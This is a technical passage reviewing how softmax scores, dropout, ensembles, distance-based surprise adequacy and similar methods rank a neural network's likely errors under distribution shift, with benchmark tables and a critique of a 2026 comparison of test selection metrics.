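Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks almost always become highly confident far from their training data. All four softmax scores then tend to zero. Temperature scaling only moves the effect farther out, because when the logits are divided by T, an input must be about T times as far away to reach the same confidence.

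Dropout passes and ensemble members are piecewise linear too, so the top softmax probability of each also approaches 1. The average output then approaches the share of votes for each class, and the max-softmax score of the mean approaches the variation ratio. Dropout and ensembles can still flag the input, but only if their passes or members predict different classes.

The theorem matters less for images than for data without fixed limits, because pixel values have a fixed range and no photograph can lie arbitrarily far from the training set. For bounded inputs such as images, Hein and colleagues proposed a training method, similar to adversarial training, that enforces low confidence far from the data. It lowered confidence there without raising the test error on the original task. This is evidence about recognising unfamiliar inputs, and does not show that errors on familiar inputs rank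 any higher by uncertainty.

Very large logits can make softmax scores tie even on ordinary data. Software usually stores softmax values as 32-bit numbers, and a value close enough to 1 rounds to exactly 1, so inputs that should have different scores get the same one. Jaeger and colleagues found this rounding on 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images for a vision transformer. Repeating the calculation with 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of its max-softmax score from 0.86 to 0.95. They recommend using 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before the softmax step. A tester who sees many scores of exactly zero should try one of these fixes before concluding that the method is at fault.

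### New classes

A standard classifier has no output for "none of these". If a network trained on digits receives a letter, any answer it gives is wrong, so an ideal ranking puts every letter at the top. But the softmax output reflects only how well each known class fits compared with the others. A capital B may look much more like an 8 than like any other digit, so the network can classify it as an 8 with high confidence.

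Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture that also included sequences from 60 other classes. The classifiers were about 80% accurate on the known classes. On the mixture, even the best method, an ensemble, was less than 65% accurate on the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence. This is a test of error detection because every prediction for a sequence from a new class counts as an error. The exact accuracy depends on the proportion of these sequences in the mixture.

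Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) report error detection and shift detection side by side in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*. They measured both by the area under the precision-recall curve, with correct answers as the positive class for error detection and familiar images as the positive class for shift detection. A random order gives a score equal to the network's accuracy in error detection and to the share of familiar images in shift detection.

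On CIFAR-10, dropout scored 97 for error detection, where a random order would score 83. It scored only 46 at separating CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, where chance is 50 because the standard test sets are equally large. An ensemble scored 99 on the first task and 90 on the second. A tester who judged dropout only by its error detection would not have noticed that it failed to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

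Ni and colleagues also tested TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and included an ordinary single network.

| Method | Accuracy | Error detection | Shift detection (photographs of textures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 58 | 89 | 79 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 52 | 86 | 74 |
| Deep ensemble | 64 | 92 | 81 |

Dropout did worse than the single network on both tasks, and the ensemble did better. The error detection figures follow accuracy, which also sets their chance level, so they do not show that the ensemble ranks its errors better.

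### Changed class frequencies

Suppose developers train a two-class network on equal numbers of each class, and its probabilities are correct for such data. They then deploy it where the first class makes up 10% of inputs and the second 90%, but the distribution of inputs within each class is unchanged. By Bayes' rule, the correct probabilities are now the old probabilities, each multiplied by its class's new frequency divided by its old frequency, then rescaled to sum to one. The multipliers are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the first class and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the second.

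| Softmax output | Network's answer | Max-softmax score | Corrected probabilities | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | first class | 0.4 | (0.14, 0.86) | 86% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | second class | 0.4 | (0.07, 0.93) | 7% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | first class | 0.1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 50% |

The top two rows have the same score but very different chances of error. The third row has a lower score than the second, but the network is about seven times as likely to be wrong on it. With two classes, all four softmax scores rank inputs identically, so switching between them cannot help. Dropout and ensembles do not solve the problem because every dropout pass and ensemble member reflects the old frequencies.

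After the shift, an answer of "second class" has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, even when the network is undecided. An answer of "first class" has more than a 10% chance of being wrong unless the network's confidence is above 98.8%. The best ranking, from most to least likely to be wrong, therefore puts almost all the "first class" answers ahead of all the "second class" ones.

The ranking stays correct among inputs that the network assigns to the same class, because the correction preserves their order. A tester who knows the new class frequencies can also repair the whole ranking by scoring each input as one minus the corrected probability of the class that the network chose. As when an ensemble scores a fixed network, the corrected output's own max-softmax score is the wrong one to use, because its top class may differ from the network's choice.

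Measurements of this effect alone are harder to find. Ni and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 whose rarest class had about 1% as many images as the most common one. Dropout's accuracy fell from 83% to 39%, and its area under the curve for error detection fell from 97 to 64. The area expected by chance fell by a similar amount. The rare classes also had very few training images, so the result doesn't separate the effect of changed class frequencies from the effect of too little data.

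### Ambiguous inputs

A test set can also contain more ambiguous inputs than the training data, though ordinary test sets have few. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test digits with the highest softmax entropy and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous.

They therefore generated ambiguous images. For each pair of classes, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They then turned points between the two classes in the compressed space into images, such as a digit that could be a 0 or a 7. They added similar images to the training data so that the ambiguous test images would not also be unfamiliar. The networks were 53% accurate on the ambiguous digits and 51% accurate on the ambiguous clothing, but their top two predictions included the correct class for 98% of the digits and 94% of the clothing.

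The table gives the AUROC of some of the scores for separating ordinary test images from three other kinds. Each cell lists the result for MNIST and then for Fashion-MNIST, averaged over four network designs. In the last column, digit classifiers received images of clothing and vice versa. The ensembles had 20 members.

| Score | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Wrong dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.73 |
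| Dropout, max-softmax of the mean | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.80, 0.73 | 0.80, 0.77 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87, 0.73 | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| Ensemble, max-softmax of the mean | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.64 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84, 0.57 | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.88, 0.70 |
| DSA | 0.48, 0.31 | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.90 |

Softmax scores were best on ambiguous images, and DSA was best on corrupted images and images from a different dataset. The ensemble's mutual information was close to chance on ambiguous clothing images, as expected, because it measures only disagreement among the ensemble's members.

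These figures measure how well a score detects different kinds of input, not errors. Weiss and colleagues call the task misclassification prediction in places, but ranking a corrupted image high counts as a success even if the network classified it correctly. The distinction matters little for images from the wrong dataset, because every answer is wrong.

Distribution shift matters a good deal for ambiguous images. If a test set had equal numbers of ordinary and ambiguous digits, a score that ranked every ambiguous digit above every ordinary one, but ordered the digits randomly within each group, would have an AUROC of about 0.79 for predicting errors.

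### Why ensemble members agree on a wrong answer

Ensemble members differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, but they share the training images, the labels, the loss and usually the architecture. Averaging their predictions cancels mistakes caused by the random differences, but not those caused by what the members share.

Suppose snow appears in every training photograph of a wolf and in no others. Five separately trained networks can all learn to rely on it. Shown a husky in the snow, all five may answer "wolf" with 99% confidence. Every uncertainty score is then close to zero, so the photograph is ranked among the least likely to be misclassified. More networks trained on the same photographs would probably make the same mistake. Randomly resampling the training set would not help either, because the wolves would still be in the snow.

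The clothing classifiers may be an example. When they were given handwritten digits, the ensemble's max-softmax score had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.73 for a single network. The ensemble members may often have agreed on which item of clothing a digit resembled. Averaging may also have made the ensemble less confident about ordinary clothing, which would increase the overlap between its scores for clothing and digits. Weiss and colleagues did not test either explanation. When digit classifiers were given clothing, the ensemble did better than the single network, so ensemble members do not always agree on unfamiliar inputs.

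### Dropout and softmax scores across many shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts, a benchmark that measures error detection under image corruption, new classes and what they call sub-class shift. In sub-class shift, the classes stay the same but their members change, for example to new breeds of an animal or tissue samples from another hospital. The team tested small convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and ran dropout with 50 passes, but did not include deep ensembles.

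Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. A random order gives an area equal to the error rate e. A perfect order gives zero risk until the user has accepted all the correct answers, and the area is then

e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

At an error rate of 6%, the area under the risk-coverage curve is about 0.002 for a perfect ranking and 0.06 for a random one. At 30%, the values are about 0.05 and 0.3. A large rise in the area after a distribution shift can therefore come mostly from lower accuracy.

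The table compares the max-softmax score of a single pass with that of the dropout average, in thousandths.

| Test set | Convolutional, single | Convolutional, dropout | Transformer, single | Transformer, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93 | 81 | 9.8 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 69 | – |
| CIFAR-100, unseen sub-classes | 230 | 217 | 70 | 76 |
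| BREEDS, unseen sub-classes | 175 | 173 | 105 | 108 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 70 | 66 | 71 | 145 |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 63 | 304 |

With the convolutional networks, dropout helped a little on six of the seven sets. With the transformer, it helped slightly on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but did worse on every shifted set with a value in the table. The tissue result, an area of 304, is extreme. A random ranking would give an area equal to the error rate, so the dropout version either misclassified at least about 30% of the images or ranked them worse than chance. Most of the harm may therefore come from worse predictions rather than a worse uncertainty score. Results on this dataset also varied a lot between training runs.

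Softmax entropy gave almost the same results as max-softmax on the transformer, differing by at most 0.4 on any corrupted or sub-class test set. On the convolutional network for CIFAR-100 it was worse, at 308 against 289 on corrupted images. Mutual information from dropout passes had no consistent advantage on unfamiliar data, although it should do well there if it measures a lack of knowledge. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, for example, it scored 88, worse than the 81 for the max-softmax of the same passes.

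Methods from shift detection did best where the shift was greatest. One of them, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, allowing for the spread of the data. With the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 219 on new classes from CIFAR-10, against 238 for max-softmax (lower is better). But it did worse than max-softmax on corrupted images, with 83 against 69, and on unseen sub-classes, with 158 against 70.

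Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they tested beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of shifts. This supports max-softmax as a default, although it performed far worse under shift than on ordinary data. The ranking of methods may be more stable than their performance, since a 2026 comparison of test selection metrics found that the metrics' ranking held across shifts.

### Malware and retinal images

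Two studies also measured error detection in specific applications. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) trained malware detectors on one collection of Windows programs and tested them on others. The hardest collection consisted mostly of packed malware, which is compressed or encrypted so that its code looks different.

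Yumlembam and colleagues used conformal evaluation, which rejects a prediction if the new file is much more unusual than held-out files of the same class. An existing version measured unusualness by a single model's predicted probability, and its rate of accepting wrong predictions on the packed files was 22.8%. Using uncertainty scores from a neural network ensemble instead reduced that rate to 16%, while the acceptance of correct predictions remained competitive.

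They also introduced a new way to choose the rejection threshold, so the result may not be due to the ensemble alone. Predictive entropy and average member entropy worked best under shift, ahead of disagreement between ensemble members.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) compared 30 dropout passes with test-time augmentation on a network that marks each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. Test-time augmentation runs the network on flipped and rotated copies of an image and measures how much the predictions vary. The AUROC for detecting wrongly marked pixels was 0.72 with dropout and 0.88 with augmentation.

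Maganti compared dropout with augmentation using different scores, mutual information for dropout and variance for augmentation. Mutual information is zero when every dropout pass gives a pixel the same probability, even if that probability is 50%. Pixels at the edge of a vessel are often this uncertain, so a fairer test would also score the dropout passes by their average output. Maganti also applied dropout at only one point, near the end of the network.

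Maganti then applied the network to two other collections of retinal photographs without retraining. The network's Dice score, which measures the overlap between the marked and the true vessels, fell by 6.5 points. The AUROC for detecting errors stayed above 0.83. That figure must be for augmentation, since dropout's AUROC was already lower on the original data. The shift made the network less accurate but left most of the ranking intact.

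### CANARY: adding a signal from the features

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY (October 2026), uses information that the max-softmax score discards. A classifier's last layer turns a vector of internal features into logits, and the score reduces these to one number. For any given input, a small change to the features affects the score most in one direction and has almost no effect at right angles to it. In a vision transformer with 768 features, an input can therefore become slightly unusual in 767 independent directions while its confidence stays nearly the same.

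Shin and Kim found that most feature-based scores add little to max-softmax, because they measure how well an input fits its class along the directions that the last layer already uses. CANARY measures what is left over:

1. Collect the features of the training inputs that the network classifies correctly, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove those directions.
2. For a new input, measure the distance from its remaining features to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class.
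3. Convert this distance and the max-softmax value to percentiles among correctly classified validation inputs, so that they share a scale. Call the results s_r and s_m, where higher means more typical or more confident.
4. Compute w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, and start labelling with the lowest values.

Developers choose the weight w on ordinary validation data. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so max-softmax always dominated.

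The evaluation covered five networks on 77 shifted versions of the ImageNet task, for 385 cases in total. Of the 77 test sets, 75 contained corrupted images, one contained natural photographs that networks often misclassify, and one contained drawings and other renditions. The measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking, which removes much of the effect of accuracy. CANARY matched or improved on max-softmax in 382 of the 385 cases by this measure and in 379 by AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002.

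The table gives the average AUROC for errors over the 77 test sets for three of the networks.

| Score | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbours (Deep kNN) | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

The gains are consistent but small. The largest in the table is 0.009, which corresponds to less than one point of APFD. The 385 cases are also not all independent, because 375 of them use corrupted copies of the same images. CANARY's clearest benefit is that it rarely makes the ranking worse. The scores in the bottom two rows are riskier. Researchers designed both to detect shifted inputs, but on the vision transformer both ranked errors worse than a random order would.

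CANARY's gain was larger where max-softmax was weaker. For two vision transformers with the same design but different fine-tuning, max-softmax had AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865 on ordinary images, and CANARY improved the AUROC under shift by 0.0008 and 0.0042 respectively. Developers can therefore estimate from ordinary validation data whether CANARY is worth using.

Outside the main experiment, a score based on distance to the boundary between classes had a higher average AUROC than CANARY on CIFAR-100 for both networks. Shin and Kim did not compare CANARY with dropout or ensembles. CANARY needs the labelled training data, but the stored features for ImageNet take up only about 0.6 GB, and scoring an input adds about 50 microseconds.

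CANARY cannot find a confident error whose features are typical of the wrong class. A husky that the network represents just like the wolves in its training set would have a small distance and a high softmax value, so both parts of the score would rank it near the bottom.

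## What does the 2026 comparison of 15 test selection metrics change?

Earlier comparisons mostly used images and looked only at finding errors. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 metrics for choosing which inputs to label, using images, text and Android apps. They tested how well the chosen inputs worked for finding errors, estimating accuracy and retraining. The softmax scores again found far more errors than random selection, but distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) found far more than the softmax scores. DSA's lead contradicts most earlier work, and nobody has explained it.

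The comparison has 30 settings, each pairing one of 13 networks with a test set. Three of the four tasks are classification (MNIST digits, IMDb film reviews and Android malware), and the fourth is predicting a car's steering angle. Thirteen settings use ordinary test sets. In the other 17, half the inputs come from shifted data: corrupted inputs, adversarial inputs, newer apps, data from another source, or data with different class frequencies.

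Zhang and colleagues averaged the number of errors found with labelling budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200, so a perfect method averages 125 if the network makes at least 200 errors. Over the 22 classification settings, DSA found 105.11 errors on average, DeepGini 59.14 and softmax entropy 58.60. Based on the individual results, random selection would find about 15.6. On the steering task, which has no softmax output, neuron coverage did best, with 66 errors against about 38 for random selection.

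The 15 methods do not include Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles, so the study gives no evidence on whether those would have beaten DSA. Max-softmax and the margin score are also missing, but they would have ranked the film reviews and the apps exactly as DeepGini did, because those datasets have only two classes.

### Why DSA's lead remains unexplained

DSA did worse than the softmax scores on clean data in Weiss and Tonella's 2022 replication, and Ma and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also found that it did worse than max-softmax. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella noted in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) that DSA had been outperformed in the earlier papers that used it as a baseline. The table shows some of the new results as errors found per 125 labels.

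| Test set and network | Accuracy | Random | DeepGini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 94.9% | 6.75 | 68.75 | 45.25 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 98.7% | 1.00 | 51.25 | 59.75 |
| IMDb, LSTM | 85.5% | 18.00 | 63.50 | 124.00 |
| IMDb, transformer | 87.6% | 18.00 | 62.75 | 118.75 |
| Android apps, DeepDrebin | 99.2% | 0.25 | 36.00 | 88.25 |
| Android apps, half from 2019, DeepDrebin | 96.4% | 5.25 | 46.50 | 125.00 |

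DeepGini and DSA are fairly close on MNIST, and DeepGini does better on LeNet-1, the only classification setting where DSA was not in the top group. On the other tasks DSA is almost perfect. In the last row, all 200 apps with the highest DSA were misclassified.

Zhang and colleagues attribute DSA's success to its sensitivity to the boundary between classes, where errors are more likely. This cannot explain its results on the IMDb film reviews, because a network with reasonable probabilities is wrong about half the time near the boundary of a two-class task. DeepGini picks the inputs near that boundary, and 51% of its picks were errors on the four ordinary IMDb settings, compared with 96% of DSA's.

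A score that is right this often would also let developers improve the network without any labels. With two classes, they could reverse its answers on the inputs with the highest DSA. In an extra test on the IMDb transformer with budgets of 500 to 1,000, DSA found an average of 610 errors per 750 labels. Reversing those 750 answers would correct 610 and make 140 wrong, raising accuracy on the 25,000 reviews by 1.9 points. Such a gain without labels is possible in principle, but it would be a remarkable finding in itself.

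One possible cause is a leak of the correct labels into the score. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), who introduced DSA in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, define it using only the network's own predictions:

1. Take the class that the network predicts for the new input.
2. Find the nearest training example, by internal activations, that the network puts in the same class, and call its distance a.
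3. From that training example, find the nearest one that the network puts in any other class, and call the distance between the two b.
4. The score is a / b.

If the code used the correct class in step 1 instead, a misclassified input would often lie far from its supposed neighbours, and errors would rank near the top of the list. Zhang and colleagues don't state which class they mean by "same-class" and "different-class" neighbours. The MNIST results are some evidence against a label leak, since a score that used the labels should have done better than 45 errors in 125 on LeNet-1.

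Two other differences between the studies may contribute. The first is the choice of layer, which matters a great deal. Weiss and colleagues cite a case in which surprise adequacy detected unusual inputs with an AUROC of 0.99 from one layer and 0.82 from another. They also found that its results can change considerably when the same network is retrained. The second is the measure. Weiss and Tonella reported APFD, which covers the whole ranking and hardly depends on the first 200 of 25,000 reviews, so DSA could be excellent at the top of the list and mediocre below. Neither difference explains why the network would misclassify almost every selected input.

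Some other published figures are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues list an accuracy of 57.3% for the Android test set with adversarial apps, so 125 random picks should contain about 53 errors, but their random selection found 11. On the adversarial film reviews, it found 39 errors, while the listed accuracy implies 71.

The conflict over DSA therefore remains unexplained. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can check which class it uses. Until they do, the result is a weak reason to abandon softmax scores, especially as DSA took about ten times as long to compute. A tester who has the training data could label the first 50 inputs from each ranking and see which set contains more errors.

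### Does the type of shift matter?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that testers need not change their method to suit the type of shift. This conclusion applies to the ranking of the methods, but the number of errors each one finds varies widely, as in the LeNet-5 results.

| MNIST test set | Error rate | Random | DeepGini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3% | 1.00 | 51.25 | 59.75 |
| Different class frequencies | 1.0% | 1.75 | 46.75 | 55.25 |
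| Half from another collection | 7.2% | 9.50 | 69.00 | 119.75 |
| Half corrupted | 7.9% | 14.25 | 76.75 | 115.00 |
| Half adversarial | 49.9% | 61.25 | 118.25 | 125.00 |

Much of the increase down the table comes from the network making more mistakes. The adversarial set is also an easy test for methods that detect altered images, because altered images must account for almost all of the network's errors on it.

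The order of the metrics is not completely stable either. Zhang and colleagues shifted the class frequencies in the Android app data by raising the share of malware to 80%. The network's errors rose from about 164 to 461, but DeepGini found only 22.75 of them per 125 labels, down from 36. MCP, which spreads its picks over pairs of classes, found 42.25. Bayes' rule predicts this failure. If the network misses malware more often than it raises false alarms, many of the additional errors are apps that it confidently classifies as harmless.

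The same kind of shift barely changed DeepGini's count on the film reviews, which was 66 with the shift and 62.75 without it. If the network trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and 80% of the new ones are positive, it is wrong on about 20% of the near ties it calls positive and 80% of those it calls negative. If it calls equal numbers of near ties positive and negative, it is still wrong on half of them overall.

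### Uncertain inputs give a poor estimate of accuracy

Testers often want to estimate a network's accuracy as well as find its errors, but inputs chosen for their uncertainty give a badly wrong estimate. The share of errors in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the network's error rate, so the bias of any other selection is roughly its share of errors minus the random sample's share.

| Method | Errors in 125 labels | Share of errors | Share minus random share | Measured gap in accuracy (points) |
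|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.6 | 12.5% | 0 | 2.0 |
| Softmax entropy | 58.6 | 46.9% | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 47.3% | 34.9 | 35.9 |
| DSA | 105.1 | 84.1% | 71.6 | 73.1 |

The last two columns differ slightly because Zhang and colleagues averaged the gaps over the four budgets. Random selection has a gap only because of chance. For an error rate e and n labels, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(e(1 − e)/n), which is 3 percentage points for a rate of 12.5% and 125 labels. Using four times as many labels halves the standard deviation.

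Extra labels improve estimates based on uncertainty scores much less than those based on random selection. With an average of 750 labels on the IMDb transformer, DeepGini's estimate was 32 points off, while random selection's was 1.3 points off. Weighting the labelled inputs cannot correct DeepGini's estimate, because a fixed ranking never selects inputs below the cut-off.

Four of the 15 methods are designed to estimate accuracy, but none of them beat random selection on average across the classification settings. DeepEST was the worst, with an error of 22.7 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses DSA to guide its sampling and so selects too many errors. A tester who needs both an accuracy figure and a list of errors should use part of the budget for a random sample.

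### Estimating accuracy from disagreement between networks

Comparing two networks' answers can give an estimate of their accuracy without test labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same architecture twice on the same training set, varying only the randomness of training. The share of unlabelled test inputs on which the two networks disagreed was close to their test error. Earlier work by Nakkiran and Bansal had needed a separate training set for each network.

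The reason lies in how the votes of many such networks would fall. Suppose a share q_c of all networks trained in this way would choose class c for a given input. Two independent networks agree on that input with probability

q₁² + … + q_C²

Vote shares are calibrated if classes with a vote share of 80% are correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other share. A randomly chosen network votes for class c with probability q_c, and if the shares are calibrated, that class is correct with probability q_c on average, so the network's chance of being right is also the sum of the squared vote shares. Expected disagreement then equals expected error, and both equal DeepGini computed on the vote shares instead of a softmax output.

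For example, if 80% of networks predict "cat" and 20% predict "dog", two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If "cat" is right on 80% of such inputs and "dog" on the rest, a random network's error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 0.32. But if "cat" is right on only 60% of them, the error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, while disagreement stays at 0.32. Disagreement therefore underestimates the error when the votes are overconfident.

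Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a tester most needs the error estimate. Checking calibration on the new data requires labels, which estimating error from disagreement was supposed to avoid. Disagreement also misses errors that the networks share, such as when they all classify a husky in the snow as a wolf.

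*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement between networks to estimate accuracy on shifted data. Across many networks, accuracy on shifted data often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on ordinary data. The agreement rate between pairs of networks also follows a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A tester can fit the agreement line without labels from the shifted data and use it to estimate accuracy there. If pairs that agree on 90% of ordinary inputs agree on 70% of shifted ones, and pairs that agree on 80% agree on 55%, the slope is 1.5 and the intercept is −65. A network with 92% accuracy on ordinary data should have about 1.5 × 92 − 65 = 73% on the shifted data.

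The tester can check without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line, and has reason to distrust the estimate if they do not. The check does not guarantee that accuracy follows the same line, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* does not claim that the pattern is universal. The method also requires several trained networks and, like the simpler version, gives one estimate for the whole test set rather than ranking the inputs.

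### Errors that share one cause

Like *DeepGD*, Zhang and colleagues counted clusters of errors, treating each as one fault. They used a pretrained network to extract features from each misclassified input, compressed the features to a few dimensions, and grouped inputs that lay close together.

To check that the clusters were meaningful, Zhang and colleagues retrained a network on 85% of the errors in one cluster, then measured its accuracy on the rest of that cluster and on the other clusters. Accuracy rose by an average of 67 to 87 percentage points on the same cluster, depending on the task, and by 16 to 32 points on the others. The clusters therefore capture partly separate problems, although they tested only three clusters per task.

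DSA found 10.16 clusters of errors on average, compared with 7.06 for entropy, 6.93 for DeepGini and about 2.7 for random selection. Finding more errors did not always mean finding more kinds of errors. On one IMDb network, DSA's 123 errors fell into two clusters, while 21 errors from random selection fell into four. DAT, which picks uncertain inputs from the ordinary data and random ones from the shifted data, found 34.5 errors in 7.5 clusters.

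Small differences in these counts mean little. On the film reviews, DeepGini and entropy must choose the same inputs, apart from ties, yet on one network the errors found by DeepGini formed 2.75 clusters and those found by entropy formed 4. Some entries are impossible, such as random selection's averages of 0.25 errors and 4.25 clusters of errors on an Android network.

A tester can also drop inputs likely to reveal the same fault as other selected inputs. DATIS, from the paper *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (ISSTA 2024), does this by measuring the distances between selected inputs. Its developers report that it beat 15 other methods on eight combinations of dataset and network.

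### Does retraining on uncertain inputs help?

In the 2026 comparison, retraining on inputs selected by DeepGini raised accuracy by an average of 3.59 points, compared with 3.69 for entropy. The best method, a form of neuron coverage, raised it by 4.37, while DSA lowered it by 0.28. Much of these averages comes from adversarial test sets. On MNIST with adversarial images, even random selection added 38 points. On the nine ordinary classification sets, DeepGini's effect ranged from −1.6 to +4.4 points, and random selection did better than DeepGini on eight of them.

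However, Zhang and colleagues measured the gains in a way that puts methods that find many errors at a disadvantage, because they tested each retrained network on the inputs that the method had not selected. LeNet-5 makes 132 errors on 10,000 MNIST digits. After random selection, about 131 of them remain among the unselected digits, so retraining can add up to 1.3 points. DeepGini selects 51 of the errors, which leaves 81 and a maximum gain of 0.8 points. The reported gains were 0.96 points for random selection and 0.45 for DeepGini, so part of random selection's lead comes from leaving more errors for retraining to fix.

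Retraining also adds noise. On one set of film reviews with changed class frequencies, DeepGini and entropy found the same number of errors, as expected. The inputs they selected must have been nearly identical, yet retraining on them changed accuracy by −0.02 points in one case and −1.27 in the other. Gaps of half a point between methods are therefore not informative.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) avoided the first problem by keeping a separate test set in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*. They retrained 71,280 networks on five datasets, repeating each experiment five times, and varied the share of shifted data among the inputs available for labelling from 0% to 100%. The table shows how often each method gave the best accuracy, out of about 192 cases per row, on three image sets altered by transformations or adversarial attacks.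 CES picks a subset whose distribution resembles that of the whole set.

| Share of shifted images | Random | DeepGini | Entropy | MCP | CES | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 47 | 21 |
| 70% | 64 | 25 | 20 | 26 | 37 | 21 |
| 50% | 29 | 40 | 23 | 45 | 22 | 33 |
| 20% | 11 | 66 | 60 | 42 | 5 | 8 |
| 0% | 18 | 47 | 41 | 42 | 25 | 19 |

The softmax scores work best when most of the new data resemble the training data, which agrees with the later robustness study, where DeepGini beat random selection on unmodified images. Random selection wins when at least 70% of the data have shifted. This pattern comes mainly from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with only shifted images, random selection was best in 16 cases, CES in 15 and DeepGini in 14. Hu and colleagues suggest that when most of the data have shifted, the network needs a representative sample of the new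 data more than it needs the hardest examples. They also found that DeepGini and entropy chose inputs much less evenly across classes than random selection did.

DAT builds on these findings. It was the best method on natural shifts, which included wildlife photographs from new cameras, and on average it beat DeepGini by 8.6 points and random selection by 1.6. In the 2026 comparison, DAT still beat the softmax scores, with an average gain of 4.01 points, but it was no longer the best method.

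Whether developers include the old training data when retraining can matter more than which metric they use to select new inputs. When all the available data had shifted and the budget was 10%, retraining only on the newly labelled inputs raised accuracy on the shifted data by 29.7 points on average but cut it by 27.4 points on the original data. Adding the old training data raised accuracy on the shifted data by 25.9 points with almost no loss on the original data. For Android apps, Zhang and colleagues instead found an advantage in using only the new inputs, which did better on the new data in 25 of 28 cases, by about one point on average.

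## Do the findings carry over to large pretrained and language models?

The findings carry over in part. Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers trained for a single task, whereas large pretrained models learn from huge general datasets before they are given a particular task. When these models choose from a fixed list of answers, simple softmax scores still distinguish errors from correct answers better than chance, though often less well than they do for a purpose-built classifier. When the models write whole sentences, a score also has to separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording.

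### Getting a softmax output from a large model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a softmax output over its whole vocabulary. For a multiple-choice question, the tester can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to one. For example, 0.40, 0.28, 0.08 and 0.04 become 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. This discards the 0.20 that the model gave to other tokens, and all four softmax scores then apply as before. If the provider does not reveal token probabilities, the tester can ask the model to write down a confidence for each class.

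Vision-language models such as CLIP learn to place images and matching captions close together in one space of embeddings, which are lists of numbers. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model classifies a photograph. The model embeds a caption such as "a photo of a husky" for each class, measures the cosine similarity between the image and each caption, divides the similarities by a learned temperature τ and applies a softmax. The temperature matters because the similarities are close together. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 give a softmax output of (0.505, 0.495) when τ is 1, and (0.88, 0.12) when τ is 0.01.

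Dropout and ensembles are harder to adapt. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) class both as needing full training and a lot of computation. Some researchers instead train several small sets of extra weights on top of one shared model. It takes less computation to run a single model repeatedly, either sampling several answers to the same prompt or rewording the prompt each time.

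Sampling the same prompt repeatedly differs from dropout because all the samples come from one probability distribution. If the answer is a single token, the share of samples that choose each option approaches the softmax output as the number of samples grows, so the variation ratio approaches the max-softmax score. Many runs therefore only estimate a number that the tester could compute from one. Rewording the prompt can add information because it changes the distribution.

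### MuCS and the first study of test selection for language models

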